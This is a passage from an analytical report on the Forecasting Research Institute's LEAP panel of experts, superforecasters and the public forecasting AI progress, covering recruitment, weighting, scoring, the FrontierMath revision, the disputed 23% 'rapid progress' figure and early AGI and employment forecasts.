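The institute also calculated the correlation between short-run accuracy and each long-term risk estimate, and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. It concluded that short-run accuracy had so far given limited evidence about whose long-run views are more credible. Someone who consulted only the most accurate quarter of participants to settle the dispute would have had no good reason to move away from the overall median.

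With 169 people, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, which rules out a strong link between these scores and beliefs about risk. If either the high or the low estimates of AI catastrophe had come mostly from people who were bad at short-run forecasting, the institute would have seen it.

The result rules out much less about skill, because 38 questions are too few to measure it well. In Aldous's simulation, the better forecaster won about three-quarters of the time over 100 questions. Over 38 questions, the same forecaster would win only about two-thirds of the time, and many participants probably answered fewer than that.

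Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. The measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, an upper limit of 0.15 on the measured correlation means the true one could be as high as 0.3. If skill accounts for a tenth, the true correlation could be nearly 0.5.

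The study could have missed a correlation of 0.3 between participants' skill and their risk estimates, and a correlation of that size could matter a great deal. If one standard deviation in risk estimates is a factor of ten, the most skilled quarter of participants would typically give estimates about six times higher or lower than the least skilled quarter. That is about the size of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on AI catastrophe.

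The choice of questions also limits the result. If "no change" does well on a set of questions, the scores mostly reward people for expecting things to carry on as they are. A catastrophe would break the trend, and it's unclear whether skill at forecasting continuity is much evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute also noted in its 2023 report that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on the 45 shorter-run questions. The survey that Epoch AI scored had the same problem.

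The more worried group did much better on the AI questions, and one could argue that only those should count because hydrogen prices have nothing to do with AI risk. I think this is the best argument for giving the experts' risk estimates some extra weight, but it is not a strong one.

The four AI results are nearly one result, since most of them reflect the same improvements in language models. Someone who generally expects fast technological change would also have scored well on AI and given a high estimate of AI risk without special insight into either. The climate forecasts suggest that the experts had this tendency.

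### What the institute changed

LEAP is in many ways a follow-up to the tournament. Murphy and colleagues write that LEAP's members have to answer all or almost all of the questions, whereas the tournament gave people random selections, which could differ in difficulty.

LEAP members forecast each question once, while tournament participants could revise their forecasts for months. A participant who revised in October had more information than one who stopped in July, so a better score may reflect only that extra information. When LEAP's organisers repeat a question in a later year, their purpose is to track changes of opinion.

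Finally, LEAP has no teams or debate because, according to Murphy and colleagues, debate in the tournament did not generally resolve disagreements. Dropping debate should also make the scores easier to interpret, because teammates who have talked for weeks tend to make the same mistakes, making it hard to tell whose skill a score reflects. But if teamwork contributed to the superforecasters' success in the geopolitical tournaments, as Mellers and colleagues thought, LEAP's members may forecast somewhat worse than they would in teams.

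## How the panel started in 2025 was built

Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament already worked on catastrophic risks, and about half of them dropped out. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute instead looked for the prominent specialists whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, and paid them for every survey they finished.

### Whom the institute invited

No register of such specialists exists, so the institute used public sources to compile a list for each of its four groups, as Murphy and colleagues describe.

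For computer science, the institute chose heavily cited AI researchers of various ages and the lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. The economists were the most-cited authors on technology, growth and AI, and members of the US Economic Experts Panel, which covers every field of economics. The industry list combined the main contributors to recent models from about 20 leading AI labs with technical staff picked at random from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Waymo. For policy, the institute picked five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks. It also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 of them took part.

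Too few people accepted, so the institute expanded its list of candidates. It added staff from the same labs and think tanks, more professors, and people who had spoken at or attended conferences on the economics of AI.

| Group | First list | Full list | Took part | Share of full list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
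| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All four | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Invitees could also recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to another 172 invitations. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 59 are missing from the table, and most of them presumably joined through these recommendations. By current job, 119 of the 339 worked in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The computer scientists included 41 professors, and the economists included 54. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

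The acceptance rate of about 7% is low, even compared with the response rates of 10% to 21% for AI Impacts' surveys. But the institute was asking people to complete a survey every month for at least three years, rather than just one. People in industry were the hardest to recruit, even after the institute nearly tripled its list of them.

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The institute invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., the company that runs Good Judgment Open, and 60 took part. LEAP reports that compare the two groups therefore compare nearly all the invited superforecasters with the small minority of experts who were willing to forecast every month. Those experts may be more interested in forecasting than their colleagues, and perhaps better at it.

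The third group is 1,400 members of the American public. Most had already put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier online studies, some of which ran for weeks. Older Republicans and people without a college degree were scarce at first, so the institute recruited more of them. The institute also had scores for 832 members of the public on 24 questions from an earlier project, all about events less than six months away. The more accurate half of these 832 did not consistently expect faster or slower AI progress than the less accurate half, so careless answers are less likely to explain why the public expects slower progress than the experts do.

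### Weighting the answers

Few experts accepted, so those who did could easily have differed from those who didn't. The institute could check for this because it had basic facts about the people on its first lists.

| Experts in wave 1 | First lists (target) | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
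| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| In the industry group | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among the respondents as on the lists, while employees of top AI labs were less than half as common. The definition of ties may partly explain the first gap. The institute counted anyone who endorsed the movement, worked on AI safety or risks to humanity, or had an employer with funding links to the movement, and it deliberately chose criteria that would overstate the number. It may also have known more about the people who joined, since those who never replied couldn't tell it how they identify.

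The institute corrected for these gaps by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. Suppose 100 experts answer, of whom 28 have ties to effective altruism and 8 work at top labs, with 4 in both groups. The first step counts each of the 28 as half a person (14/28), so that together they count as 14, and everyone else as 1.19 people (86/72). The eight lab employees now count as only 6.8 people in total, because the first step halved the weights of four of them. The second step raises the lab employees to 18 by multiplying their weights by 2.66 and everyone else's by 0.88.

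This raises the effective altruists' share again, to about 16%, because four of the lab employees have ties to the movement. The procedure therefore repeats both steps until both shares reach their targets. By then, a lab employee with no ties to effective altruism counts more than eight times as much as an effective altruist outside the labs.

The institute weights respondents on eight characteristics at once, including age, gender, education and continent. The weighted percentages come within four points of the targets. It also gives each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight, which reduces the influence of policy experts, who made up about a third of respondents. No one knows how many experts of each kind there are, so equal shares are a judgement call. The 18% target for lab employees likewise depends on how many names the institute chose to draw from each lab. Weighting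 makes the respondents resemble the institute's first lists, which reflect its view of whom policymakers would consult.

The weights made little difference. On a typical question the experts' median did not change, and the largest shift in the first three waves was 0.38 standard deviations of the forecasts on that question. Murphy and colleagues also saw no meaningful change in the results when they reduced the influence of respondents with ties to effective altruism. This is good evidence that the overrepresentation of effective altruists did not drive the panel's early forecasts.

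The weighted results are much weaker evidence about the people who refused. In wave 1, lab employees made up 8% of at most 339 experts, or about 27 people. Weighting roughly doubles their influence, but they were all willing to fill in a forecasting survey every month. Those who declined may have been busier, more worried about confidentiality, or surer that very advanced AI was close. If they would have answered differently, giving the 27 more weight cannot correct for that. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the characteristics they used might not capture all the variation in opinion.

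These missing people could move a median only so far. If lab employees had their full 18% share and all of them forecast more AI progress than the panel's median, the answers below the median would all come from the other 82%. The new median would be the value that 61% of those other experts fall below (50/82), instead of 50%. On the work-hours question, the median would rise from 18% to perhaps 23% if the experts outside the labs were spread as the whole panel was. That change is noticeable but small next to the disagreement already on the panel.

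Weighting can't add kinds of people who were missing from the lists. About 60% of the people on the first lists lived in North America, 23% in Europe, 14% in Asia and 3% elsewhere, so the "median expert" in a LEAP report mostly reflects expert opinion in the United States and Europe.

### What members do each month

Each wave has a theme. The first three covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. The fourth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered how AI might speed up its own development. Later waves dealt with robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and long-run timelines. The ninth, in May and June 2026, covered major risks.

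The institute takes ideas for questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction sites, its academic advisory board and panel members. It sometimes uses the answers from one wave to write questions for another. In wave 1 it asked members to describe, in their own words, the main cognitive limitations of AI. It listed the common answers, such as made-up facts and a lack of long-term memory, and in wave 2 asked what share of the expert panel would call each one a serious limitation by the end of 2030.

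For each question, members see background information, the resolution criteria and, where data exist, a chart of past values. They type in their forecasts or drag points on the chart, then explain their reasoning. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and superforecasters generally wrote more. The institute then removes or corrects impossible answers. For example, one question asked for the highest score that any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The record was already 19% and couldn't fall, so the institute raised any lower forecast to 19%. It corrected or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts overall.

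The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29. The timer stops whenever someone leaves the survey page, so these figures exclude time spent looking things up elsewhere. The institute drops people who average under 15 minutes a survey and also write fewer than ten words per explanation. It requires both because some members finish quickly after skipping questions on which they have inside information. Only 2 experts and 35 members of the public met both criteria in the first three waves.

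Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. Everyone can also win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. At the median times, the fixed payments come to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 an hour for superforecasters, who spend twice as long on each survey. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may explain some of the difference, and comparing average scores won't separate effort from skill.

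Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, gave the institute $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Murphy and colleagues name one other funder, Craig Falls. Paying 270 experts for a year, roughly the number who answered waves 2 and 3, costs $540,000, or about one year of the Open Philanthropy grant, so recruiting many more experts or asking much more of the current ones would require more money. Open Philanthropy has long been a main funder of effective altruism, so the institute's own staff would count as having ties to the movement under the definition the institute applies to its experts. The LEAP paper's academic co-authors include the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Matthew Salganik, both at Princeton, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters.

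### Who stayed

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from wave 1 to wave 2 (August 2025), and then by only 4% from wave 2 to wave 3. People often try a new panel once and leave. Policy experts had the largest loss of any group between waves 2 and 3, at 7.2%, but that is only about seven people.

The 23% figure for the fall in expert numbers from wave 1 to wave 2 looks too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. If 277 is 23% below the wave 1 number, about 360 experts completed wave 1, which is more than the 339 who completed at least one of the first three waves. If both 277 and 339 are right, the fall was at most about 18%. The 23% may come from dividing by the wave 2 number instead of the wave 1 number, since 339 is 22% more than 277.

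The panel depends on keeping the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both wave 1 and wave 8, which closed in May 2026. At most 399 people from those groups completed wave 1, so about two-thirds or more were still taking part nine months later, a far higher share than in the 2022 tournament. At least 204 of the 264 are experts, because the panel started with only 60 superforecasters.

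### What the design gives up

Changing the theme every month lets the institute ask about new developments while people care about them and test the panel on a wide range of questions, but it leaves little room for repeats. The institute planned to repeat some questions once a year, and the first repeat, the question about AI's impact on society, came only in wave 8. Each repeated question replaces a new one in a survey that already takes most experts longer than the 30 to 40 minutes they were promised.

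Yet repeating questions is the best reason to run a panel. Repeated questions show when experts change their minds and, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, could help to identify those who respond best to new evidence. The institute could get more out of the panel by repeating two or three questions in every wave, even if that meant covering fewer topics.

Because each month has a theme, most members also have to forecast outside their own field, and only some of them are experts on any one question. An economist has to forecast scores on mathematics benchmarks, and a computer scientist has to forecast employment by occupation.

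Showing past values on the screen saves members time and makes the scores fairer, because otherwise a good score would partly reflect who had looked up the current figure. But a wrong figure on the screen can mislead everyone in the same direction, and averaging the forecasts does not remove a shared error. Murphy and colleagues accept that the shared information makes members' forecasts less independent.

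On the work-hours question, for example, members saw a past value of 2%, from an early version of a study. The updated study put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the number members saw, but only a little more than four times the revised one. An expert who reasoned from growth rates and expected a ninefold rise would have said 37% if the screen had shown 4.1%. It isn't clear how many members reasoned that way. The question's description also quoted a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, which may have reduced the effect of the 2% figure. The institute has run experiments that change the default values in its forecasting tool, and the results should show how strongly members rely on the numbers they see.

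Choosing experts for their prominence makes the panel useful even if they forecast badly, because governments will ask them for advice anyway and it helps to know what they expect. A professor with 7,000 citations has shown that she is good at research, but the selection did not test whether she can put sensible probabilities on events. There are probably too few specialists with good forecasting records to fill four groups. Many of them would also be enthusiasts who have spent years on forecasting sites, so a panel made up only of them would be less informative about what the AI field as a whole believes.

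LEAP members don't debate, so they can't correct one another's misunderstandings. A few minutes of discussion would probably have exposed the opposite interpretations that spoiled the question about AI in school lessons. Members can still learn something from one another, because the institute publishes the main arguments behind high and low forecasts after each wave.

The Delphi method is a compromise between silence and open debate. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. That would let an economist learn why computer scientists expect a benchmark score to jump, without weeks of argument. Sarma and colleagues list long timescales and experts dropping out as the method's traditional weaknesses. A second round every month would also add work for people who already give up most of an hour. Running one once or twice a year, on a few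 important questions, would take less of their time. The institute could record the first answers separately and still score them as independent forecasts.

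## How the panel's questions are resolved and scored

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sets out in advance who will resolve each LEAP question and how, so that the forecasts can be scored. Ground-truth questions are resolved using outside facts, such as a published benchmark score, while panel-resolved questions are resolved using what the panel's own members say at a later date.

### A benchmark question from start to finish

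In wave 1, FRI asked panel members to forecast the highest accuracy any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath by 1 January 2026, 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2031. The question covered the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty. A quarter of these problems are at the level of a strong undergraduate, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist. FRI excluded a harder fourth tier that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, was adding at the time. FRI told members that the record in April 2025 was 19%, held by OpenAI's o4-mini.

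To resolve the question, an FRI employee confirms the best score that Epoch AI has reported by each date. If there is no credible report, FRI decides with advice from at least three specialists in testing AI models, none of them on the panel. Murphy and colleagues list the cases in which FRI would treat Epoch's reports as unavailable:

- Epoch has changed the problems in some way other than adding Tier 4. FRI then pays Epoch or another contractor to test leading models on the problems as they stood in April 2025, and turns to the outside specialists only if that proves impossible.
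- Nobody has published a score in the year before the resolution date, perhaps because models already score above 90% and testers have lost interest. The specialists then advise on the answer.
- A model has done much better because it saw the problems in training. FRI may then adjust or disqualify the score.

### When the benchmark changed

The first of these cases came up within a year. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. It released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in the first three tiers, and another 19 corrected or removed in Tier 4. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays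 Epoch's announcement, adds that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

Correcting 123 problems is more than adding a tier, so on a plain reading FRI has to resolve the 2028 and 2031 forecasts using the original problems, including their errors. The 2026 date had passed before the correction. Using the original problems is fair to the forecasters, who made their predictions about that version of the test, and it keeps the three dates comparable.

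It also means that FRI would be measuring AI with a faulty test, since a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Tiers 1 to 3 originally had about 300 problems. If all 128 of the corrected or removed ones had been impossible to get right, even a perfect model would have scored only 57%. The real ceiling is probably much higher, since some errors would not have stopped a model from giving the expected answer. But the median expert forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. If the ceiling were 85%, for example, the experts who expected at least 90% would be wrong however good AI became.

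The choice of version could also reverse which members look more skilled. Suppose the best model at the start of 2028 scores 60% on the old problems and 85% on the corrected ones. A middle forecast of 60% would get a perfect score on the old version and a penalty of 12.5 on the new one. A middle forecast of 85% would get the opposite scores. FRI could publish both sets of scores and keep the original version as the official one, so that readers can see how much the errors affect the results. It would need Epoch's help, because the problems are unpublished.

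Other ground-truth questions depend more on judgement. There is no official figure for driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, so FRI estimated the starting figure by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by an estimated daily total of 13.6 million, which gives 0.27%. Another question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. AI counts as having substantially helped only if a majority of five outside specialist mathematicians, who have no forecasts of their own at stake, agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

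### Questions the panel settles itself

No statistical office reports whether AI progress has been fast. For wave 1, FRI therefore described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Writing | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Respectable short stories | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems |
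| Moderate progress | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | AI helps teams make rapid but incremental advances |
| Rapid progress | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | AI shortens years of work to months, weeks or days |

Only capabilities count, whether or not anyone uses them. A system must also be about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

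FRI asked members what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. In December 2030 it will ask the panel to choose, and the resulting percentages will be the answer. The vote measures expert opinion, although FRI labelled this question "ground truth".

The reasoning behind such questions predates LEAP. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that long-range scenarios are hard to score objectively, so organisers should also test how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. Without these questions, a panel could ask only about things that have a published number. Murphy and colleagues also cite Karger and colleagues' 2021 experiments on reciprocal scoring as evidence that a group's combined estimates can be accurate.

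The people who vote in 2030 may not be the people who made the forecasts. FRI has committed to running LEAP only until mid-2028. If the panel has ended or changed significantly by December 2030, FRI will recruit a new one with the mix it described to members in wave 1: 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% from industry and 10% economists. Only 22% of the experts who joined were computer scientists, so their share would nearly double on a replacement panel. The difference probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of the four groups.

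### Rewarding an honest vote

A member who forecast in 2025 that 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" has a reason to choose it herself in 2030. With about 300 voters, her vote moves the result by a third of a percentage point, so it barely affects her score. Reluctance to admit a mistake may influence her vote more than the score does.

FRI told members that it would collect the votes with an "intersubjective metric", under which people are paid based on how their answers compare with other people's. When the paper came out in November 2025, FRI had not chosen a metric and was running experiments to help it decide. Murphy and colleagues name two candidates, reciprocal scoring and choice matching.

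Under choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, each member would vote for a scenario and predict how the rest of the panel will vote. Her payment would depend partly on the accuracy of her own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of the members who voted the same way. Suppose she thinks progress has been rapid and expects 40% of the panel to agree, while those who think it was moderate expect only 20% to vote "rapid". By her own estimate, their predictions will be worse than hers by $(0.4-0.2)^2 = 0.04$ on a squared-error score. She therefore expects to earn more by voting "rapid", as she believes, than by voting "moderate" and having her payment depend partly on their less accurate predictions.

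This works only if people with different opinions also expect different results. FRI publishes the panel's forecasts after each wave, so by 2030 members with different opinions may expect nearly the same vote. Honest answers would then be rewarded hardly more than dishonest ones.

### Scores and prizes

For ground-truth questions and votes like the one in 2030, FRI uses the Brier score for probabilities, the quantile score for ranges, and squared error for single numbers. Under squared error, a member's best answer is the average of the outcomes she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

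FRI can't add these scores because the questions use different units. A middle forecast that misses AI investment by $100 billion is penalized 50 points, while one that misses a benchmark score by 20 percentage points is penalized only 10. FRI therefore plans to adjust each question's scores for their average and spread before it awards accuracy prizes. If a member has a penalty of 10 on a question where the average is 14 and the standard deviation is 4, her adjusted score is −1, or one standard deviation better than average. On another question, a penalty of 50 against an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 becomes +0.5. In similar work, FRI has often trimmed extreme values first, so that one absurd forecast doesn't inflate the standard deviation and make everyone else's adjusted scores nearly the same. Murphy and colleagues left the full method to a later update.

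A member's chance of winning a prize grows with the share of questions she answers, and FRI promises that answering a question will never reduce that chance. This protects people who join late, but it lowers the chances of lab employees who skip questions because they have inside information.

FRI also gives prizes for written explanations, which human judges and language models score against criteria that FRI keeps secret to prevent gaming. In wave 1 there were ten prizes of $200. These were the only rewards for the question about AI's overall impact by 2040, which gets no accuracy scores because FRI considers it too subjective to resolve. FRI repeated the question in spring 2026.

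### The 23% dispute

Murphy and colleagues reported in their November 2025 paper that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match the "rapid" scenario. However, FRI had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", not how likely the scenario was.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy. Another user, titotal, wrote the fullest account, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and raised the discrepancy with Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger at FRI.

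A share and a chance can be very far apart. Here are three invented members who should all answer 23%:

| What the member believes | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | Chance that progress really is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid progress won't happen, but 23% of members are easily impressed and will choose it anyway | 23% | About 0% | About 0% |
| There is a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that 95% of members choose "rapid"; otherwise 5% do | 23% | 20% | 20% |
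| There is a 50% chance of rapid progress, but only 40% of members would recognise it and 50% would say "moderate"; otherwise 6% choose "rapid" | 23% | About 0% | 50% |

The whole panel could therefore expect 23% of members to choose "rapid" while giving almost no chance that "rapid" wins. The answer does set an upper limit, because a member who saw more than a 46% chance that at least half the panel would choose "rapid" would have to expect a share above 23% (half of 46%). So if members answered the question as FRI wrote it, the average expert's chance of a majority for "rapid" was between 0% and 46%.

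They probably did not all do so. The second member in the table is sure that the share will be either 5% or 95%, yet that member's best answer under squared error is 23%, which is certain to be wrong in the member's own view. Answering 5% gives an expected penalty of 1,620, against 1,296 for 23%. Few people would work that out mid-survey, after reading several pages of scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said in a forum comment that he had misread the question. FRI's staff had also confused the versions. A footnote in the paper described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, which matches neither the main text nor the question.

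FRI corrected the paper within weeks. The paper now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but some members may have entered their own probability of rapid progress instead. If most of them did, the original sentence would have been roughly right by accident. Nobody can now tell how many did, so the 23% is poor evidence for either claim.

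Karger defended the question's design, saying that FRI wants to score its panel and that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. He added that even if a hypothetical stubborn member, Bob, will say "rapid" whatever happens, FRI can still learn from what Bob expects his colleagues to say, and can reward him if he predicts their answers correctly. Another forum user added that people may be more candid when they describe what others think. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A member who thinks the panel will vote at random might give the same answer as one who trusts it completely.

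titotal's suggested replacement is to ask for the chance of each scenario directly, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. FRI could not score the first answer, but it could score the others. This is clearly better than the original question. It would take members longer, which is a real cost in a monthly survey, but FRI already spends time on at least one question that it will never score.

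The two sides also disagree about how much the error matters. Karger said that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that this point did not affect them much. titotal agreed that the rest of the paper stood, but considered this one of its key questions, because only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole. Both are right, because the error does little damage to the paper but affects the 23% figure, which may well be the one number a reader remembers.

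Bouchard's other main objection was that the scenarios could push people towards higher expectations. Even "slow progress" includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and members had no option for less progress than that. FRI had told members to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow". The answers are therefore usable, but the scenarios may still have raised expectations. They also combine software with household robots, so a member who sees rapid progress in one and slow progress in the other has to decide which counts for more.

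### The vote on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a similar question in spring 2026 with better wording. Members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. FRI reports that the median expert said 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster said 80% and 2047. Here the 80% is a probability, but of most panelists agreeing that AGI exists rather than of AGI existing.

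titotal's argument shows how the probability of a vote can differ from the probability of the thing itself. Imagine a member who thinks the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should give a 36% chance that the panel declares it, because $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. With the same opinion of the panel, a member who gives an 80% chance of a vote for AGI must think AGI itself is about 86% likely. She expects the vote to be less likely than AGI itself because, by her own figures, there is about a 9% chance that the panel misses AGI and only a 3% chance that it declares AGI wrongly.

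The recorded year is the year in which the panel votes that AGI has arrived, which could be long after it arrives or some time before. FRI's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. No voter could check every occupation, so members will have to vote partly on their general impression. A footnote in FRI's summary describes the date differently, as the first year in which a system outperforms the best humans on most non-physical work. Like the 2025 paper, the footnote doesn't mention the vote.

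The dates also assume that the vote happens. A member who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of a majority by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. If a majority agrees in, say, 2035, FRI can score everyone's probability straight away, but members who doubted that it would ever happen can't be proved right until 2100.

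## The first year of forecasts and the outcomes so far, 2025 to 2026

A vote on AGI may be decades away, but LEAP's members have also forecast benchmark scores, investment and the use of AI at work, and some of those forecasts can already be compared with outcomes. AI has mostly done better on benchmarks than the typical member expected. There is far less evidence about how quickly people and firms are adopting AI, and it doesn't clearly show whether adoption has been faster or slower than forecast.

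In its report on wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believed about other topics. As of 4 December 2026, it does not appear to have published accuracy scores for anyone on the panel. The scores below come from applying FRI's scoring rules to its published medians and are not FRI's own. They show how accurate the panel's typical answer was, but not which members were right.

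### What the panel expected

In the first three waves, the median expert expected AI to grow quickly from a small base. AI's share of US electricity use would rise from about 1% in 2024 to 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. (All US data centres now use a little under 5%.) Private investment in AI would double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. The share of adults using AI daily for companionship or emotional support would rise from 6% in 2025 to 15% in 2030.

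Wave 4 asked about technology companies. The median expert thought people with up to a year's experience would remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 top firms until 2040, half their share in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.

Experts, superforecasters and the public often gave similar medians. These are some of the questions on which they differed:

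| Question | Starting point | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | 0.27% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| The same share in 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | No estimate | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 | 36 GW | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
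| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Not yet | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 1.5-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

### Who expects more from AI

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts with the public on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%. The difference is consistent but not large. A randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 times in 100. With 1,400 members of the public, even small gaps are statistically significant.

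The public is sometimes less cautious than the experts. It expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new drug sales in 2027, while the experts expected 1.6%. It also gave the "rapid progress" scenario 26%, compared with 23% from experts and 14% from superforecasters, but this comparison is weak because there was confusion over what the question asked.

In 2025, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the same 68 forecasts, more on 4% and about the same on the rest. In 2026, they expected AI to reach the milestones in the last two rows of the table two years earlier than experts expected, and their median date for the panel to agree that AGI exists was three years earlier. Three questions are too few to establish a reversal, but superforecasters no longer seem to reliably expect less from AI than experts do.

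Superforecasters also have the most positive view of AI's effects. In wave 8, 69.8% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of superforecasters.

The four kinds of expert hardly differed. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as economists and industry staff, and found a significant difference in 32, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Some groups had only roughly 60 people, so the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results are therefore only fair evidence against the idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than people at AI companies.

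The heads of AI companies expect faster progress than the panel does. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. The median expert on the panel gave a 25% chance that members would agree by 2039 that AGI has arrived, assuming they ever do. Allowing for the 20% chance that they never do, that comes to about 20%.

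Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. The leaders rarely define their terms, and when 2025 ended there was no agreed way to check Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably surpass any single human by then. The paper also quotes some of the leaders' boldest statements. Even so, differences in definition can't fully explain a gap of a decade or more.

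Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. By comparison, the median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, rather than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. A quarter of the experts expected the number to fall by more than 4%.

These forecasts don't isolate AI's effect, so the median of 2% is weak evidence against Amodei's warning. LEAP asked only for total white-collar employment, which a recession would also reduce. FRI ran a separate survey on the economic effects of AI to look into the causes, and Murphy and colleagues planned for a later wave of LEAP to ask about employment under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Forecasts for those scenarios would show whether experts who expect fewer jobs attribute the decline to AI.

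### How much experts disagree, and how unsure they are

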